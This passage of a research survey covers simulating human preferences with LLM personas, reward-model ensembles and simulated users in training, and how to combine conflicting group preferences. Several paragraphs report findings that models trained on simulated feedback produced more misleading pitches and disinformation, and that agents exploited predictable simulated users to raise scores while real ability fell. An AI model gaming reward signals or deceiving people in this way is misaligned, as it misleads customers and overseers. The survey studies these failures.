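The left side adds up the weights of the functions $r_j$ that score $y_1$ higher, and $p^*$ is the share of people who prefer $y_1$. The reward functions therefore serve as donors, but instead of choosing them from a ready-made pool, the developer trains each new one to correct the errors of those already in the ensemble.

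Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, but that an ensemble with an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ needs only on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ functions. They trained eight functions on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B. Two to four functions were enough to match the division of opinion on new prompts better than any single ranking could.

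The definition has two limits that matter for training. It averages the error over replies from the original model, so an ensemble can be well calibrated at the start and badly calibrated on the replies that training produces. It also covers only pairwise comparisons. Suppose half of a population ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50, and nobody puts B first. In another population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair again splits 50 to 50, but a third of people put B first. The two populations produce the same pairwise data, just as two towns with different joint distributions can have the same published totals.

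### Results with real people

*LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (Kang, 2025) sets out when a developer can replace a human panel with personas without changing the rules of the exercise. The optimiser must see only the overall score, and the score must depend only on what the optimiser submitted. Under exactly these conditions, the replacement is like running the same test on a different population, such as Jakarta instead of New York. Personas can therefore provide an orderly benchmark, but a product tuned to please them may still fail with the people they replace.

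In *TextBO* (Kang and Yoganarasimhan, 2025), an optimiser improved advertisements using the simulated preferences of personas from Twin-2K-500. It beat two strong competing methods in all eight advertising scenarios, but the evaluation used the same simulated preferences, so a test with real customers could have come out differently.

El and Zou (2025) ran such a test in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had GPT-4o-mini play 20 personas who chose between pairs of sales pitches, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the winning pitches and the personas' comments. After this single, fairly light round of training, simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitches about 56% of the time, and real people chose them in 520 of 925 comparisons, also 56%.

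The training also made some outputs less honest. The share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The largest increase was in social media posts by another model, Qwen3 8B, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, although it fell for Llama on the same task. An accurate mixture does not prevent this, because real people may also prefer a pitch that makes false claims.

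Simulated users can also serve as conversation partners during training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, against different simulated users, while other models scored the conversations. They then compared each trained copy with the original on WildBench, a set of real requests that language models grade, and had 283 people test two of the copies on writing tasks:

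| Simulated user in training | Wins against the original, WildBench | Wins against the original, people |
|---|---|---|
| Model told to act as a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| The same, with a real opening message | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Model given a persona, such as an impatient user | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training against the plain role-playing simulator gives the clearest example of improvement that exists only in simulation. It raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the original. The trained assistant's score also fell to 72.9 when it talked to the fine-tuned simulator instead. Testing with a simulator that wasn't used in training is therefore a cheap way to catch some failures before recruiting people.

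Personas helped on WildBench but did not close the gap to real data. A larger role-playing model made no clear difference, while a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant. WildBench probably favours the fine-tuned simulator somewhat, because the benchmark's requests and the simulator's training data come from the same collection of chats. However, the fine-tuned simulator also had an advantage in the human study, which used other tasks.

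Personas may work better when researchers fit them to real behaviour. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that evolves personas until their conversations resemble those of real users on 19 features, such as message length and how often they push back. The researchers trained two customer-service agents based on Gemma 4 31B, one on chats with ordinary simulated users and the other on chats with a mixture of ordinary simulated users and evolved personas. In 239 chats with 36 people, the second agent completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the first. It took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6% for the first. If the chats were divided about evenly between the agents, the seven-point difference in success could easily be due to chance. The reduction in unwanted actions is somewhat stronger evidence that the evolved personas helped.

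An agent in training can more easily exploit a simulated user whose reactions vary little. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user and its replies had very little randomness, the agent's training score kept rising while its real ability at the task fell. More random replies largely prevented this. The low variety of many persona pools could therefore do more damage in training than in a survey forecast.

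Simulated users are also unreliable graders. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators deal with the same customer-service agent on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. They also overrated the agent. GPT-5.1's overall scores were too high by 18% of the scale. Overrating every agent equally would not change their ranking, but cooperative users may help weak agents more than strong ones.

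Simulations can understate or overstate the size of an effect. *UserArena* (2026) compares simulations of an online shop with a live experiment on two ways of ranking products. Several simulators built for the task showed only 2% to 30% of the real difference in clicks. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas*, however, personas who read news stories reacted several times more strongly than people did. A developer therefore can't correct simulated effects by dividing them all by a standard factor.

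As with survey estimates, combining many models as judges adds little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked 32 models whether one sentence follows from another, a question on which people often disagree. The panel matched the human division of opinion only as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. In a small panel of the most accurate judges, replacing one or two with weaker judges that made different mistakes improved the panel's accuracy and variety.

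### Predicting preferences and combining them

Suppose a mixture passes every test and predicts exactly how much each person would like any reply. When people disagree, the developer still has to decide what the model should aim for. The table shows satisfaction out of 100 with three replies, in a population where 70% of people belong to group A and 30% to group B:

| Reply | Group A | Group B | Average | Worse-off group |
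|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 90 | 20 | 69 | 20 |
| Balanced | 65 | 60 | 63.5 | 60 |
| Gentle | 30 | 90 | 48 | 30 |

Maximising average satisfaction selects the blunt reply, while protecting the worse-off group selects the balanced one. The balanced reply lowers average satisfaction by 5.5 points but raises group B's by 40. Both rules use the same predictions, so improving the mixture's fit cannot settle which reply is right.

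The argument for averaging is that it counts everyone equally. If group B were only 1% of the population, choosing the balanced reply to help them would lower the average by about 24 points. Others may prefer the other rule because averaging can let a large group's mild gains outweigh a severe loss to a small group, which may lose on every question.

The worst-off rule also depends on how the developer defines the groups. Suppose group B's score of 60 for the balanced reply is the average of two halves, one at 95 and the other at 25, and its members agree about the other two replies. If the halves count as separate groups, the lowest group score is 20 for the blunt reply, 25 for the balanced one and 30 for the gentle one. The rule now selects the gentle reply, which has the lowest average.

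Averaging requires only the population's totals, so a mixture fitted to totals may be enough. The worst-off rule requires an accurate score for each group, and a mistake about one persona can decide the result. It ignores the groups' sizes, and therefore the fitted weights, as long as every group is present. A mixture can reproduce all three averages in the table even if its scores for groups A and B are wrong.

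Both rules also assume that satisfaction scores are comparable across people, so that one person's 60 means the same as another's. Most preference data record only which of two replies a person chose. That is enough for a majority vote, which the blunt reply would win, but not for measuring how strongly the minority objects.

Sometimes the developer can avoid choosing one reply for everyone. Halpern and colleagues describe training a separate model on each reward function and letting users pick one. In the example, group A would get the blunt reply and group B the gentle one, and satisfaction would be 90 in both groups. They warn that too much personalisation can create echo chambers. Personalisation also isn't possible when everyone must share one output, such as a public notice. The developer could instead pick a model at random for each request, in proportion to the weights. That would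 preserve variety, but average satisfaction would be only 62.7, slightly below that of the balanced reply.

Technical settings can also determine whose preferences count. Halpern and colleagues show how to remove outliers, the reward functions that disagree most with the population, while limiting the damage to calibration. At the strictest threshold their theorem covers, a function in a perfectly calibrated ensemble is an outlier if it disagrees with the population more than twice as often as the best possible function does. Groups A and B rank the three replies in opposite orders, so a function that represents group A disagrees with the population 30% of the time, and one that represents group B disagrees 70% of the time. Group B's function would therefore be an outlier, and a developer who removed it would remove the views of 30% of the population.
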